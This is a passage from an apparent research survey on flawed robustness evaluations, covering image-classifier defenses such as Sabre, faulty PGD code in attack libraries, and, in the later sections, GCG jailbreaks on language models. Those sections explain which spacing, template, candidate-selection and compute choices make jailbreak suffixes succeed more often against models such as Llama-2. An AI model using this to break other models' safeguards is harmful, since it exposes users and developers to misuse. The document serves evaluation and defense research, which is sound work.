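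### Discretization and a reversed step

The third version, from late May 2024, changed about 300 lines of code. Carlini says the paper documented none of these changes. One new step made continuous values discrete, which shattered the gradient.

Carlini commented out the line while generating the adversarial images, and robust accuracy was again 0%. This is cruder than BPDA because it also removes the discretization from the forward pass, a shortcut that had badly weakened the attack on thermometer encoding. The attack still worked here, which suggests that the discretization did little except block gradients.

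A fourth version appears in the last revision of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, dated July 1, 2024. The attack's step size had the wrong sign, so every step of PGD lowered the classifier's loss and made the image easier to classify correctly. More steps or a larger perturbation limit would only have moved the attack further in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the sign and broke the defense again.

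This last fault is a plain implementation error. The third is closer to a failure to adapt the attack to the defense, because standard PGD code will always fail against a step with no gradient. The second is a mixture of the two, because the new rounding step needed a gradient substitute and the one in the code was wrong.

### The weakened rival

*Sabre* reported that adversarial training, the main competing defense, had about 30% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3, instead of about 90%. Published tests of properly trained versions range from 89% to 93%, depending on the number of attack steps and random starts.

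This mistake would have mattered even if Sabre had worked. If Sabre had kept 93% accuracy at 0.3, its lead over adversarial training would have been 63 points with the faulty copy and about 3 points with a good one. In fact, the evaluation overstated Sabre's robustness, understated that of adversarial training, and ranked the two in the wrong order.

The fault here was in a copy of a defense rather than an attack, as in the 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning. One possible cause is that the rival trained against an attack with too few steps. But a low step count does not necessarily ruin adversarial training, as Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed on CIFAR-10. They trained classifiers against an attack that takes a single step, and then tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts, at a limit of 8/255:

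| Attack used in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 44% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 46% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 0% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 51% |

With the right settings, one-step training worked nearly as well as seven-step training, but the wrong settings left the classifier with no robustness, even though it still labeled about 85% of unmodified images correctly. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which the classifier learns to resist only the attack it trains on. They suggest this is why earlier researchers had dismissed one-step training as useless.

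These results are for CIFAR-10, so they don't establish what went wrong on MNIST, where the perturbation limit is almost ten times larger. But they show how easily someone can build a bad copy of adversarial training without noticing, since accuracy on ordinary images may look normal. Comparing the copy's robust accuracy with the published figure would have exposed the problem.

### The response from Diallo and Patras

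Diallo and Patras have responded to the case mostly in their correspondence with Carlini. They maintained that the first code release was incomplete, so breaking it did not break the defense they had evaluated. They said they had left the rounding step out of the paper because they lacked space and did not consider it fundamental to the method.

Carlini finds the two parts of this answer hard to reconcile. The defense should work without the rounding step if that step is not essential, and the paper should have described it if it is. The results suggest that it is essential, because accuracy was 0% without rounding, and the robustness that remained on MNIST with rounding was no better than rounding alone had achieved.

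No version of the code could correctly measure 92.66% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, or higher accuracy under attack than without one. The paper's results are therefore wrong even if they came from a different version than the one released, as they may have, since research code often changes between an experiment and its public release.

By Carlini's account, Diallo and Patras said after the second break that they had another fix, but did not supply code or a description of it. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks and then asked the conference's program chairs for help, both without result, before publishing on May 6. The third version of the code came a few days after the conference, which ran from May 20 to 23 (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, *Agenda*, 2024).

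*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* includes a reply from Diallo and Patras that answers the earlier criticisms but not the later breaks. They do not appear to have published a separate response, an erratum or a corrected version of their paper.

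## One attack, several software libraries

The faulty code behind the Sabre results distorted one paper, but a fault in a public software library reaches every evaluation that uses the library. Many researchers load standard attacks such as PGD from these libraries instead of writing their own. Using a library is still often safer. Hu and colleagues, for example, left out the sign function when they wrote their own PGD. But versions of the same attack can differ a good deal between libraries, and sometimes several libraries have the same fault.

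### A success found and then lost

PGD produces a series of images as it searches, and any of them may fool the classifier. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks returned the last image, even when it had failed and an earlier one had succeeded.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat, and the attack takes five steps. The margin below is the score for "cat" minus the highest score for any other class, so a negative margin means the classifier is wrong.

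| Step | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original image) | 2.0 | cat |
| 1 | 0.9 | cat |
| 2 | −0.2 | dog |
| 3 | 0.5 | cat |
| 4 | 0.2 | cat |
| 5 | 0.3 | cat |

The image from step 2 fools the classifier and stays within the perturbation limit, so a real attacker could use it. But the library returns the image from step 5, and the evaluator records a failure. PGD can lose a success like this because its steps have a fixed size. If the region where the classifier errs is narrow, the next step may overshoot it.

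Let $s_t$ be 1 if the image at step $t$ fools the classifier and 0 otherwise. The evaluator should count the maximum over all steps but receives only the last value, and

$$s_T \le \max_{0 \le t \le T} s_t.$$

The fault can therefore only lower the attack success rate, which makes the defense look stronger. It can also make an attack do worse when it runs for longer. In the example, the attack would have succeeded with two steps but failed with five.

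Pintor and colleagues found the fault in Foolbox 3.3.3, CleverHans 4.0.0, Torchattacks 3.2.6 and version 1.11.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), and think earlier versions most likely had it too. They class it as an implementation error, which is debatable for plain PGD because the usual formula specifies how to move the image but not which point to keep. Even if it isn't an implementation error, it is wrong to count only the last point.

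How much this matters depends on the defense. The k-winners-take-all defense, which Tramèr and colleagues had already broken, keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes the loss change abruptly. When Pintor and colleagues repeated its original evaluation on 100 images, it kept 67% accuracy, but on 23% of the images PGD had found a successful change and then moved on to an unsuccessful one. Counting those images as successes would have lowered accuracy to 44% without any other change to the attack. Their fully repaired attack lowered it to 9%, but that attack also took more steps and averaged gradients over 2,000 random points, so most of the further drop has other causes.

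They found no lost successes on an adversarially trained classifier, which kept 48%. The fault was thus enough to give k-winners-take-all a lead of 19 points over adversarial training, where a correct count would have put it 4 points behind. (A gap of 4 points means little with 100 images, and the two attacks used different step sizes and numbers of steps.)

The effect is harder to interpret for a defense that transforms each image at random. Against that defense, PGD found a successful input but then lost it on 33% of images, about as many as the 32% on which the defense had seemed to withstand the attack. But a randomized defense sometimes gives a wrong answer by chance, so some of those inputs might not have succeeded a second time.

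AutoAttack, a bundle of attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to test classifiers, has a related problem. If it can't find a change that fools the model it is attacking, it returns the original image. This is harmless when the evaluator attacks the defense directly. But in a transfer test, the evaluator attacks a substitute model and then tries the resulting images on the real target. AutoAttack discards altered images that narrowly failed against the substitute, even though they might have fooled the target.

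A few lines of code around the attack can fix the error by storing the best point so far and returning it at the end. Pintor and colleagues want researchers to retest the affected defenses once the libraries include this change. It is unclear how far the libraries have adopted it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still described keeping the best point as "an improvement over many existing libraries", but did not name them.

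### Comparing attacks on equal budgets

*Evaluating the Evaluators* summarizes a larger comparison, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. *AttackBench* ran nearly all of them with their default settings, so the results show roughly what a user gets by running an attack as supplied.

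Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes. Limiting steps instead would have been less fair, because a step of ordinary PGD takes one forward and one backward pass, while other attacks take more. The number of passes per step can also differ between versions of the same attack, and some code for the CW attack uses two backward passes per step where one would be enough.

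The benchmark counts queries with code wrapped around the classifier, which leaves the attack itself unchanged. Once an attack has used up its budget, the wrapper returns correct labels and zero gradients, and the attack keeps running but makes no progress. The wrapper also saves the best image found, so the last-point fault doesn't affect the scores, and any differences between libraries must come from something else.

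Attack success rates depend on the perturbation limit, and an attack may do well at one limit and badly at another. Cinà and colleagues instead look at how quickly robust accuracy falls as the limit rises from zero. A good attack needs only small changes, so it leaves little area under that curve. They compare each attack $a$ with an imaginary best attack $a^*$, which takes for every image the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. With $\rho$ for accuracy on unmodified images, $A$ for the area under the curve and $\varepsilon_0$ for the limit at which $a^*$ fools the classifier on every image, the optimality score is

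$$\xi(a) = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A(a)}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A(a^*)}.$$

For example, if three images are correctly labeled at first and the smallest known changes for them are 1, 2 and 3, then $\varepsilon_0$ is 3 and the area for $a^*$ is the average change, 2. An attack that needs changes of 2, 2 and 3 has an area of 7/3 and scores $(3 - 7/3)/(3 - 2)$, or 67%. An attack that never succeeds with a change smaller than 3 scores zero. Cinà and colleagues average an attack's scores over several classifiers to get its global score.

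A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the benchmark did better. Adding a stronger attack later would lower the other attacks' scores.

### Two versions of APGD

Libraries differ most on Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The differences are in global scores, and the size of a change to the input is measured in different ways. AdvLib is another attack library, and EAD is an older attack.

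| Attack | Measure of change | Test images | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | Sum over all pixels | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code, AdvLib) | 26% (ART) |
| APGD | Largest change to any pixel | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% (original code, AdvLib) | 77.5% (ART) |
| APGD | Largest change to any pixel | ImageNet | 97% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) |
| APGD | Straight-line distance | ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original code) |
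| EAD | Sum over all pixels | CIFAR-10 | 70% (Foolbox) | 53.3% (ART) |

With no limit on how much it could change an image, ART's attack fooled the classifiers on 98.8% of images. It scored 26% because it needed much larger changes than the best attacks did.

Cinà and colleagues trace the gap in the first row to a default setting. ART starts APGD from five random points, while the original code and AdvLib start from one. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they weaken it because APGD works within a fixed limit, so the benchmark has to run it at ten different limits to find the smallest that works. That leaves about 200 queries for each limit. Five starts could use 1,000 queries at a single limit, which would use up the budget after two limits, before the attack had tried the smaller ones.

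This is hyperparameter drift, not a bug, and the low score depends on how AttackBench searches. If someone tested a defense at a single limit, with no cap on queries, the extra starts would only add computing time. The number of starts also may not explain the whole gap. In the detailed results, the 90.9% comes from a later variant of APGD designed for this measure of change, while the 26% comes from ART's plain APGD. In the second row, where both versions are plain APGD, ART is 20 points behind instead of 65.

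On ImageNet, the original code did far worse than AdvLib's rewrite. Cinà and colleagues point to the default loss, which is cross-entropy in the original and a ratio of differences between the classes' raw scores in AdvLib. That is plausible, although the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10. An evaluator who treated the inventors' code as the standard would have picked the weaker version in this case.

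*AttackBench* also counts five programming errors, of which it describes three:

- The original code for an attack called BB crashes unless every image in the batch is already misclassified at its starting point.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks fails on a batch if one of the labels equals the number of classes, because the code then reads past the end of a list.
- FMN in Foolbox crashes when it pulls an image back into the permitted range, in the version that limits how many pixels may change.

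Crashes like these are unlikely to distort a published number, because the run stops. Foolbox's version of BB is more worrying because it ran to the end but fooled the CIFAR-10 classifiers on only 38% to 43% of images. With no limit on how much it could change an image, it should have fooled them on all images. Either the code is faulty or the attack cannot work properly within 2,000 queries, and in both cases a low success rate from it would not be evidence of robustness.

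### The DEEPSEC rankings

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, had earlier tried to compare attacks and defenses by re-implementing them in a single platform. Their project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defenses. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, examined four attacks and one defense from the platform and found a significant flaw in each.

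The four attacks succeeded less often than they should have:

| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 30.4% | 66%, Carlini's version on the same model |
| JSMA (changes a few pixels) | 76% | 95%, CleverHans |
| BIM (repeated FGSM) | 75.6% | 100%, earlier published result |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, earlier published result |

The FGSM result is the most convincing because both versions of the attack targeted the same model. In an early draft, Carlini describes copying the DEEPSEC model into the software that CleverHans uses and confirming that the copy gave the same answers with the same confidence on every image. The CleverHans attack then succeeded about twice as often as the DEEPSEC paper had reported, and its images also fooled the original model. Carlini did not yet know what was wrong in the code.

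Chance does not explain the gap. In 16 runs, DEEPSEC's own FGSM succeeded 32.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average. Ling and colleagues reported no error bars, and with this much variation between runs, many of the differences between attacks in their results could be noise.

DEEPSEC implemented PGD adversarial training incorrectly. Its version trained on unmodified images as well as attacked ones, used a small network where Mądry and colleagues call for a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the training data instead of 83. This version ranked below a weaker form of adversarial training, the reverse of what earlier studies had found. Errors in re-implementing a good defense changed the ranking, as they did for the rival classifier in the Sabre paper.

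The comparison would have been flawed even if the code had been correct. Ling and colleagues described their test as white-box, but they created adversarial images on an undefended model and replayed them against each defense. This measures whether attacks transfer, and transferred attacks are much easier to withstand than attacks designed against the defense itself. They also ranked defenses by average accuracy over all the attacks. A defense that always stops nine attacks and never stops the tenth would average 90%, even though an attacker could succeed every time by using the tenth.

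The attack rankings were also misleading, because DEEPSEC tested defenses only on images that had fooled the undefended model. Against PGD adversarial training, a one-step attack called LLC seemed to beat its repeated version, ILLC, by 39% to 16.3%. But ILLC had fooled the undefended model on all 1,000 images and LLC on only 134, so DEEPSEC never tested the other 866 LLC images on the defense. The percentages therefore represent about 52 images for LLC and 163 for ILLC.

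Ling and colleagues do not seem to have answered the critique in print, although Carlini also presented it as a poster at the conference where their paper appeared. In an undated note in the description of their code, they wrote that they had "re-constructed" all of it for readability and adaptability, but they did not mention the critique or corrected results. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, they last changed the code on May 21, 2019, the month the critique came out.

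### Shared code, shared faults

In a 2019 critique, Carlini advised comparing any rewritten attack with an existing version and named CleverHans as a source of correct ones. Three years later, Carlini and other researchers found the last-point fault in CleverHans. Comparing it with Foolbox, ART or Torchattacks would not have exposed the fault, because their versions of PGD also discarded earlier successes. Two papers that test a defense with the same library, or with libraries that share a fault, can therefore report closely matching results that are both wrong.

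Using one library throughout a comparison looks fair, but a shared fault can still favor one defense over another, as it did k-winners-take-all.

A single correction to shared code reaches everyone who installs the new version, whereas each private rewrite has to be fixed separately. This also applies to toolkits for attacking language models. But a correction doesn't change published results. Someone has to rerun the affected evaluations, and can identify them only if the papers name the library, its version and the settings.

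## GCG on language models: tokens, templates and precision

White-box attacks on language models also depend on shared code, and that code can go wrong in more places than PGD code can. An image classifier takes a grid of numbers as input, and PGD changes those same numbers. A language model takes a list of tokens. A tokenizer produces them from the user's text, and the chat template adds its own tokens around them. GCG skips these steps and edits the token list directly. If its code builds a list slightly different from the one the model would normally receive, the attack still runs without an error. GCG can usually lower the loss on any list of tokens, so the loss curve looks normal. But the final success rate then describes an attack on a slightly different conversation.

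### What the loss leaves out

If the agreeing phrase that GCG aims for consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$, and $x$ is everything the model reads before it, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Each term of the loss is computed as if the model had already written the earlier tokens of the phrase. In a real reply, the model has to produce the first token itself, and if that token starts a refusal, the low loss on the later tokens does not help the attack.

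Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found this pattern in suffixes that had a low loss but failed against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The loss on the first token was much higher than on the rest. An invented example with a phrase of 20 tokens shows how this misleads GCG:

| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 10% | 60% |
| Probability of each later token | 99% | 85% |
| Total loss | 2.5 | 3.6 |
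| Likely reply | Refusal | Agreement |

GCG selects suffix A. But evaluators often use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. With suffix B, every token of the phrase has a probability above one half, so the model writes the whole phrase. With suffix A, the model can start a refusal instead, even if the refusal's opening word has a probability only slightly above 10%.

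A falling loss is weak evidence that the attack is working, and an implementation error that affects the first token can make the attack much less effective.

### An invisible token before the reply

The whitespace fault that Beyer and colleagues describe can affect that same token. Suppose a model has learned to start its replies with a token that contains only a space. If the target phrase lacks this token, GCG tries to make the model write an agreeing word where it would normally write the space. If the model then starts its reply with the usual space, it is writing a sequence the attack didn't optimize. Adding a space that the model doesn't normally write causes the same problem.

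Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a compact rewrite of GCG, can add a space before the target phrase, but this option is off by default. In the original experiments, Zou and colleagues used each model's default conversation template unmodified, so the template determined the spacing. nanoGCG users have to know which spacing suits their model, since no single setting works for every model. A wrong choice weakens the attack and makes the model look more robust.

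*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit of twelve attacks with corrected code, reports an ASR up to 28% higher for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same figure that Beyer and colleagues give for the whitespace fault. The two papers probably report the same experiment, since they share three authors, the later one cites the earlier, and the model, attack and figure all match. Even if the experiments were separate, the later result would not be an independent confirmation.

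Beyer and colleagues attribute the effect to the whitespace token, but *AdversariaLLM* attributes it to several corrections together, including end-of-turn tokens and a stricter filter on suffixes. If both papers describe the same experiment, whitespace may account for only part of the effect.

It is also unclear whether 28% means percentage points. The wording suggests that it does, because the earlier paper gives the effect as a loss and the later one as a gain, and only a difference in points is the same size in both directions. A relative fall of 28% would take an ASR of 50% to 36%, but returning to 50% would require a relative rise of 39%. Loose wording could also explain the match.

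*AdversariaLLM* plots the ASR at every step of the attack and counts a request as a success once any suffix so far has worked. The "up to 28%" may therefore be the widest gap between the curves, not the gap at the end of the run.

### Templates and system prompts

Some implementation choices change the result without being clearly wrong. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B in several set-ups that a careful researcher might use. The attack success rate was 47% without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and between 71% and 85% with one.

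It is a little surprising that the attack succeeds more often with a system prompt, since developers often use system prompts to make models safer. The highest and lowest figures differ by 38 points for the same attack on the same model. A researcher who attacked an undefended model with a system prompt and a defended copy without one could report a fall from 85% to 47% for a defense that did nothing. Leaving out the system prompt changes the setting, which is legitimate if the model's real users would also leave it out. The comparison fails only if its two sides use different settings or if readers assume the other setting.

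The chat template can have opposite effects on different models. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares finished and unfinished harmful requests, with and without the template. Applying the template lowered the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and raised it on Qwen3-4B. Omitting it by mistake would therefore make Llama look less robust than it is and Qwen more robust, which can reverse a ranking of models. Unfinished requests succeeded more often than finished ones in every case, with or without the template.

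Using the template that comes with a model does not always prevent errors. *AdversariaLLM* reports that some models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, have templates that differ from their developers' own. Others have wrong end-of-turn tokens or a length setting that truncates long inputs incorrectly. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same code can give different results on different days. The AdversariaLLM toolkit therefore saves the complete list of token numbers that the model read at each step, including the template and system prompt, so that others can check exactly what was attacked.

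A defense can depend on the system prompt too. A model trained to resist attacks under one system prompt may look more robust, but also more overcautious, under that prompt than under another. Testing harmful requests under the training prompt and harmless requests under the other would then make the model look better on both measures than it does under either prompt alone.

Users of the original GCG code seem to have run into these problems early. One report in Ecosyste.ms' *llm-attacks/llm-attacks issues and pull requests* concerns which part of the input the code selects on Llama-2, and a proposed fix was still open. Another user asks whether the demonstration should have two beginning-of-sequence tokens. Others say that the optimization is unstable, that the success rate is very low or that they cannot reproduce the paper's output. These are unconfirmed complaints, and some may come from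 users' own mistakes. One user got an error message because the code was trying to match 20 tokens with 21, but an extra token elsewhere in the input might have gone unnoticed.

### Suffixes that nobody can type

The faults described so far mostly weaken GCG, but another makes it look stronger than it is. GCG chooses tokens one position at a time, so it can build sequences that the tokenizer would never produce from text. For example, a suffix might contain the tokens "un" and "happy" next to each other when the model's vocabulary also has a single token for "unhappy". If an attacker types that suffix into a chat window, the tokenizer may turn "unhappy" into the single token, and the model then receives a sequence that GCG never tested.

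Attack code usually converts each candidate suffix to text and back, and drops it if the tokens change. nanoGCG does this by default. But in the version of GCG that *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the code keeps all the candidates in a round if every one fails this check. The attack can then continue from a token sequence that typed text would not produce.

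If the code tests the suffix alone, the check also misses token merges at the suffix's edges. A request that ends in "note" and a suffix that begins with "book" may each come through the conversion unchanged, but if no space separates them, the tokenizer may merge them into "notebook". The same can happen where the suffix meets the template. *AdversariaLLM* converts the whole conversation at once, which catches merges at both ends.

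In a test on 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this stricter filter removed 56.4% of the candidates, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG's filter. The difference affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older filters could not be produced by typing.

The 94% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a run can count as "affected" even if its final suffix is typable. Each run had 250 candidates, and the stricter filter caught an extra 1.7% of them. If these were spread at random, about 99% of runs would contain at least one. For a published ASR, the relevant number is the share of successful suffixes that nobody could type, which *AdversariaLLM* doesn't report.

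This error overstates the attack's strength and makes the model look weaker. As with control tokens in a suffix, the "success" lies outside the threat model. The error can also partly hide a whitespace fault, because it raises the ASR while the whitespace fault lowers it. An evaluator who repaired only the filter would see the ASR fall and might conclude that the model was more robust than previously thought. GCG's ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose after all the repairs, so the faults that lowered it must have had a larger combined effect than those that raised it.

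Filtering can also make the attack search less thoroughly than its nominal settings imply. If about 55% of the candidates fail the check and the code doesn't draw replacements, a round that starts with 512 candidates has only about 230 left to compare.

### Number formats

Language models usually run with 16-bit numbers to save memory. One common format, bfloat16, keeps about eight binary digits of precision, so between 16 and 32 it can only represent multiples of 0.125. If a model's raw scores for two tokens are 20.00 and 20.05, both become 20.00, and the software has to break a tie created by rounding. Another common format, float16, would keep the two scores distinct because its steps in that range are about 0.016. The usage examples from Gray Swan AI load one model in float16 and another in bfloat16, so a user who copies them may change the format without thinking about it.

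Small rounding errors can make GCG pick the wrong candidate in a round. This alone is probably not serious, because a candidate that wins by a rounding error must have nearly the lowest loss. It is more worrying if GCG finds a suffix in one numerical format and the evaluator tests it in another. The suffix is then a transfer attack on a slightly different model, so it is probably weaker.

Quantization, which stores each of a model's weights in 8 or even 4 bits, changes the model more. It can change the model's safety behavior and its response to a given suffix, so the ASR could rise or fall. For this reason, *AdversariaLLM* makes users choose the format explicitly, but it gives no separate figure for the effect on GCG.

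### One reply at a time or many at once

Evaluators usually send prompts to the model in batches, which is much faster than generating replies one by one, and add filler tokens to the shorter prompts so that all have the same length. This can change the replies, although in theory it should not, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order and rounded sums depend on the order. Under greedy decoding, if two tokens have nearly the same score, a tiny difference can make the model pick a different one, and everything after it can differ too.

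The differences *AdversariaLLM* reports are larger than rounding should cause. With a standard Hugging Face function and prompts of unequal length, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced its unbatched reply of up to 256 tokens only 19% of the time. With the toolkit's own batching code, it did so 71% of the time. A second test counted how many tokens matched the unbatched reply on average before the two diverged:

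| Model | Standard function | *AdversariaLLM* |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 23.05 | 40.95 |
| Zephyr-7B-R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 |
| Phi-3-mini | 54.50 | 45.55 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.70 | 30.15 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.30 | 52.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.50 | 52.85 |

In the extreme case, Zephyr-7B-R2D2, the batched reply from the standard function typically went wrong at the first token, which decides between agreement and refusal. The HarmBench team trained this model as a defense against GCG, so a batching fault could distort the comparisons that robustness papers make. On Phi-3-mini, however, the new code did slightly worse than the old.

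The direction of the result is clear for five of the six models, but its exact size is not, because some of the figures appear inconsistent. If 71% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies matched over a full 256 tokens, the average match should be above 180 tokens, but the reported average is 53. Many of the replies may have been short refusals, which would explain the difference. The paper also reports an overall improvement factor of 2.12, while the averages in the table give about 2.5.

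A refusal can be reworded and still be a refusal. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested how often batching changes the verdict as well. On three small models, batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the labels on ordinary ability questions. Most of the apparent safety changes came from the automatic scoring. Manual review of 63 candidates found that the model's behavior had really changed in only 17, which lowers the rate to about 0.16%.

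Across 15 models, Kadadekar counted 159 label changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, and the rate of change in individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. To check the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the label had changed. The label changed again in 22 of them with the standard software and in none with a version that computes the same result regardless of the batch.

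Batching therefore seems a minor problem for ordinary prompts. However, none of these tests used adversarial suffixes, and GCG suffixes may be more fragile. GCG stops improving a suffix when its budget runs out, which can leave the model close to refusing. A small numerical change could then undo the jailbreak.

A single comparison is not enough to tell whether batch size changes a model's output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models (2026)*, one reply from Qwen3-8B changed at token 58 when the prompt ran in a batch of eight, but not in batches of 32 or 128, so an evaluator who checked only the batch of 32 would have found no difference. Later repetitions did not show the same pattern.

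### Successful suffixes that GCG throws away

Even correct code can miss suffixes that work, because GCG returns only the one with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun also tested the other candidates on the model.

The experiment used 30 harmful requests and, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, ran GCG for 1,000 rounds of 256 candidates per request. The lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 6 of the 30 requests, but at least one candidate succeeded on 23. On Vicuna-7B, counting any successful candidate raised the number only from 28 to 30, because GCG was already near the maximum. The usual rule of scoring only the lowest-loss suffix therefore made Llama-2, the harder target, look much more robust, and Vicuna only slightly more so.

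They also tested universal suffixes, which GCG optimizes on several requests at once and then applies to new ones. They saved only the lowest-loss suffix from each round. Trying all the saved suffixes raised the ASR on Llama-2 from 23% to 83%.

Thirty requests is a small sample, but a larger run supports the same conclusion. While collecting training data for a model that writes suffixes, Liao and Sun found that at least 318 of 445 requests (71%) had a suffix that worked on Llama-2.

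This resembles the last-point fault in the image libraries, but GCG's published description includes the lowest-loss rule, so code that follows the rule has no bug. Counting success by this rule understates what the attack found.

Whether the higher count is fair depends on the attacker. Someone with the model's weights can test every candidate in private and use one that works, so a white-box evaluation should count any success. An attacker who must send each attempt to a monitored service can't try the roughly 192,000 suffixes per request used in a later experiment.

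With so many attempts, even a rare judging error can also produce false successes. If the judge wrongly accepted one reply in 10,000, 192,000 failures would produce about 19 false successes. Liao and Sun required two automatic judges to agree, but still acknowledge some false positives. Isolated mistakes can't explain the result, because the attack found an average of about 12,000 successful suffixes for each request it broke. A judge that consistently misread one type of reply could still inflate the count.

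*AmpleGCG* presents loss as a poor guide to success, which is true for picking a single winner. But low loss still improves the odds. The averages for the 30 requests imply that a randomly chosen candidate would have worked about 4% or 5% of the time, while the lowest-loss suffix worked 20% of the time. Searching by low loss is sensible, but ignoring the other candidates afterward is a mistake. nanoGCG makes it easy to check them because it returns the suffix from every step along with the one that had the lowest loss.

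### Fewer steps under the same name

Gray Swan AI writes that nanoGCG's default configuration runs GCG "as described in the original paper". That is accurate for the algorithm but not for the amount of compute, because the default is 250 steps, half as many as the original. nanoGCG's usage example restores the 500 steps but cuts the candidates per step from 512 to 64.

| Configuration | Steps | Candidates per step | Candidates per request |
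|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 500 | 512 | 256,000 |
| nanoGCG, default | 250 | 512 | 128,000 |
| nanoGCG, usage example | 500 | 64 | 32,000 |
| Liao and Sun, for Llama-2 | 1,000 | 256 | 256,000 |

The shorter run may make little difference on a model that GCG breaks within the first hundred steps. It should matter more on a resistant model, where successes come late. If so, the default overstates robustness most for the models that already appear most robust.

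*SECA* (2025) reduced the settings much further. It proposes a way to make models give false answers by rewording questions, and compares it with GCG. The task differs from jailbreaking, but the baseline problem is the same. It ran nanoGCG for 300 steps with 32 candidates per step, or 9,600 candidates in total. That is less than 4% of the original number, so a poor result for GCG is weak evidence of what the full attack could do.

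*SECA* gives limited GPU memory and GCG's low efficiency as its reasons for restricting the attack, but memory alone didn't require so few candidates. nanoGCG has separate settings for how many candidates it compares in a step and how many it evaluates at once, and *SECA* set both to 32. Lowering only the second would have saved the memory without changing the search, though the run would have taken much longer. The two settings are easy to confuse because "batch size" means the number of candidates per step in the original paper and the number evaluated at once in nanoGCG. One user of the original code complained that the term is ambiguous.

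Differences like these help explain why GCG has no agreed success rate on Llama-2. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published figures of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%, all for Llama-2-7B on the same collection of requests. The 88% comes from a universal suffix tested on the 25 requests that GCG had optimized it for, so it doesn't belong in the list. Zou and colleagues reported 56% for suffixes optimized separately for each request. Without the 88%, the highest figure is still almost three times the lowest.

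*Sockpuppetting* attributes the spread mainly to randomness in GCG. Randomness is unlikely to explain a spread this large, because GCG runs separately for each request, so good and bad luck should mostly cancel out across requests. With 100 requests, the standard error of the success rate is at most 5 percentage points. Differences in settings, judges and code are more plausible causes, although we can't tell from the published numbers alone how much each contributed.

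The GCG baseline in *Sockpuppetting* did about as well on Gemma and Llama-3.1 as sending the harmful requests with no attack. *Sockpuppetting* acknowledges that its code may have weakened GCG by stopping early if it found no better candidate for a number of steps. Newer models may also resist GCG better. The paper says its advantage over GCG should be treated as relative to this baseline, which is a fair description of what such a comparison can show.

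The lowest figures for Llama-2 appear in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which breaks down the JailbreakBench results by the origin of the requests. Depending on the origin, GCG succeeded on 2% to 6% of requests on Llama-2 and 78% to 83% on Vicuna. The choice of requests therefore explains little of the difference from the original 56%. The Vicuna results show that the attack worked in general, but they can't rule out a fault that affects only Llama-2, such as a misplaced space. An attack that combined a written prompt with random search succeeded on 85% to 100% of the same requests on Llama-2, so the model was not too hard to break. On the group where GCG succeeded on 2% of requests, this attack lowered the upper bound on robustness from 98% to 15%.

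## Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt from their papers

The published GCG results for Llama-2 come from papers with different settings and judges, so they can't be used to measure how much an attack usually changes when someone rewrites it. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (ICML 2026), Fang and colleagues measured this more directly by having language models rebuild 30 published jailbreaks and testing each copy under conditions close to those in the original paper. This appears to be the largest comparison of its kind, but none of the 30 attacks uses gradients, so the results don't cover faults like the misplaced tokens that weaken GCG.

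### Planning, coding and auditing

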